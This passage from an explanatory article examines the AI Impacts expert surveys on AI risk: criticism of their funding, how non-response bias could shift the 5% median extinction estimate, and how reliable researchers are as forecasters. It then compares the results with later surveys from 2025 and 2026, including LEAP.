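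Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues did not include FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. The survey would have missed people who publish only at those conferences even if everyone on the list had replied.

Other critics point to the surveys' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 research, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. This funding links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that some people in the field think the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues.

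Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias to suit the funders. The team has published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the work, though not her motives. The funders' interests could more plausibly have affected the choice of subject. Someone with other priorities might have asked thousands of researchers for detailed forecasts about privacy or labour rights instead.

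### Who replied

Grace and her colleagues tried to keep people's views about risk from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. But it linked to earlier surveys, and some recipients would have recognised Grace or her organisation.

In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, well known for its warnings about AI. Some invitations had no logo. Each combination drew replies from 8% or 9% of recipients before the reminders went out. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Still, a strong effect of the logos would probably have been visible.

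People could also leave after seeing the questions, and about 15% of those who looked at the 2023 survey left without answering any. Grace considers the possible bias small because they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. The bias is probably small, but in the most extreme case it would be enough to change the median. If about 490 people left this way and all of them would have put less than 5% on the worst outcome, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. Many of them presumably left because they were busy.

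In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and another 5% at the end, also the least worried, skipped the extinction-or-disempowerment question. In that case, the medians would still be 5%.

The same reassurance isn't available for 2022, when only 73% of participants finished the survey. If the 179 participants who didn't answer the five-outcome question would all have put zero on the worst outcome, the median for the whole group would be about a third of the way up the actual answers, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway. A quarter of those answers were zero, so the median could have been well below 5%.

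Women also responded less often, at about 66% of the overall rate in 2023, and generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so even if all the women who replied had given the worst outcome a 0% chance, correcting for their low response rate would reduce the mean of 9% by only about a third of a percentage point.

Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have made the results slightly more worrying.

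These comparisons cover only characteristics that the team could look up for people who did not reply. The team couldn't look up their opinions, so it checked the respondents for signs that opinion affected who replied. Researchers who work on preventing an AI catastrophe are probably overrepresented, and a few wrote to make sure that like-minded colleagues had received invitations. They would presumably say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that only 10.3% of respondents chose. Even if everyone who chose that answer put at least 5% on the worst outcome and was removed, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have put at least 5% on it, and the median would still be 5%.

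Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which supports the same conclusion. People who could barely remember thinking about superhuman machines are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey in order to warn the world about them.

Both results make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5%, but a milder bias among everyone else is still possible. A researcher who feels vaguely uneasy about AI might be slightly more interested in the invitation than a colleague who thinks the subject is silly, even if neither has thought much about it.

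A mild bias in who replied could move the median. Suppose that exactly half of the invited researchers would put at least 5% on the worst outcome, and that 17.4% of this half replied, compared with 12.6% of the other half. The overall response rate would be 15%, and 58% of respondents would give the worst outcome at least 5%, as in the real survey. With any larger gap, the true median would be below 5%. Women's response rate differed from the average by a larger proportion than this, so a gap of this size between people with different opinions is quite possible.

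The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is more secure. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if people with that view had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 23% of the researchers invited.

Grace has some evidence about sceptics who refuse to take part. In 2024 her team gave people who did not want to take the survey a link for explaining why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, so their answers can't show how common any reason for refusing is. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

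She suggests that a better test would be to offer some people much more than $50. A large payment should attract researchers who don't care about the subject. If the answers showed less worry as the response rate rose, the difference would give an estimate of the bias.

### AI researchers as forecasters

Even a perfectly representative survey would only show what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs may be a poor guide to the future. They note that subject experts have often forecast poorly, that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that there is no established method for making such judgements well. Researchers may also lack knowledge of the politics and economics that will affect how AI turns out.

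Respondents disagree so widely that many of them must be far from the truth. Their average can still be fairly accurate if some guess too high and others too low, because those errors partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove any error that the whole field shares, even if more researchers are surveyed.

Some critics go further and argue that nobody has a valid basis for such numbers. A weather forecaster can base a 5% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but nobody has ever seen HLMI. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather fund research into each risk and benefit.

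Grace has two replies. The first is that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true, but the survey answers show that it's false. This reply is convincing because it depends only on some researchers being worried, which would be true even with the non-response bias in the example above. It doesn't show that those researchers are right.

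Her second reply is that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is betting on some view of its benefits and harms. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a government should use AI researchers' guess rather than the much lower one from the superforecasters in Karger's tournament. Grace calls the answers rough estimates, and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. In practice, she and Dietterich don't seem to disagree much.

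The result for respondents who had thought little about the subject is a reason to trust the median less as a forecast. If they gave the same median as the whole sample, careful thought can't have had much effect on it.

Nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known results. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks such forecasts. They recommend preparing for a range of scenarios rather than planning around one number.

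Forecasts of particular milestones are easier to check, and one of them was badly wrong. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

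One miss doesn't prove that AI researchers always give dates that are too late. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. Someone who is wrong about when a machine will do mathematics could also still be right about whether its long-run effects will be good. But the miss is a reason not to assume that expertise in building AI brings much skill in forecasting it.

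### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Researchers gave the latest published ESPAI answers more than three years ago, before they had seen any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Several newer surveys cover similar topics, but with different respondents or questions.

The most regular is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has these medians for the experts:

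| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's rapid scenario is the closer one to HLMI, and its 10% is twice ESPAI's 5%. This doesn't show that experts have become more worried, because the questions differed. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity should be more likely than extinction. LEAP's question also wouldn't count a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, though some ESPAI respondents may have included it under "extremely bad". And LEAP's experts had to imagine rapid progress by 2030, whereas ESPAI respondents could imagine HLMI arriving at any time.

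The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a broader question about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The experts' figure isn't directly comparable to the 68% of ESPAI respondents who were net optimists in 2023, because LEAP's experts were judging one country over two decades and chose a single answer instead of dividing probabilities among outcomes. Someone who expects 20 good years followed by a disaster would count as an optimist in LEAP but could be a pessimist in ESPAI.

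LEAP has one advantage over the published ESPAI results, because it follows the same people over time. In the summer of 2025, panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Nine months later, the average among experts who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. That is a small but real change in their views on how much AI will matter, though the scale doesn't measure whether AI will be good.

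*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than lab leaders suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

A very different group answered a survey in February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question covered any cause, not only AI, and most of these people were probably at the summit because they already took such risks seriously. None of them answered below 5%, whereas 42% of ESPAI respondents did on the five-outcome question in 2023. ESPAI's sample is clearly not made up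 mainly of people like these, though it may be biased in other ways.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The centre asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them reply in their own words. Grace criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, which is far below ESPAI's.

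The two surveys conflict less than the headline suggests. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about something more likely or more immediate. In 2023, ESPAI respondents also rated extinction-like scenarios well below false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question elicits the concerns that come to mind first, so it doesn't measure what probability people would give to a danger they didn't mention.

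*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported the most recent result, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may have moved towards caution since then, but the questions were different, since one was about policy and the other about which speed inspires most optimism. Favouring a slowdown also doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster, because people can want one over jobs, misuse or fear of extinction.

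A survey would continue the ESPAI series only if people who had recently published at the same venues answered the five-outcome question, with the same definition of HLMI. Of the later surveys, only the unpublished 2024 round could continue the series.
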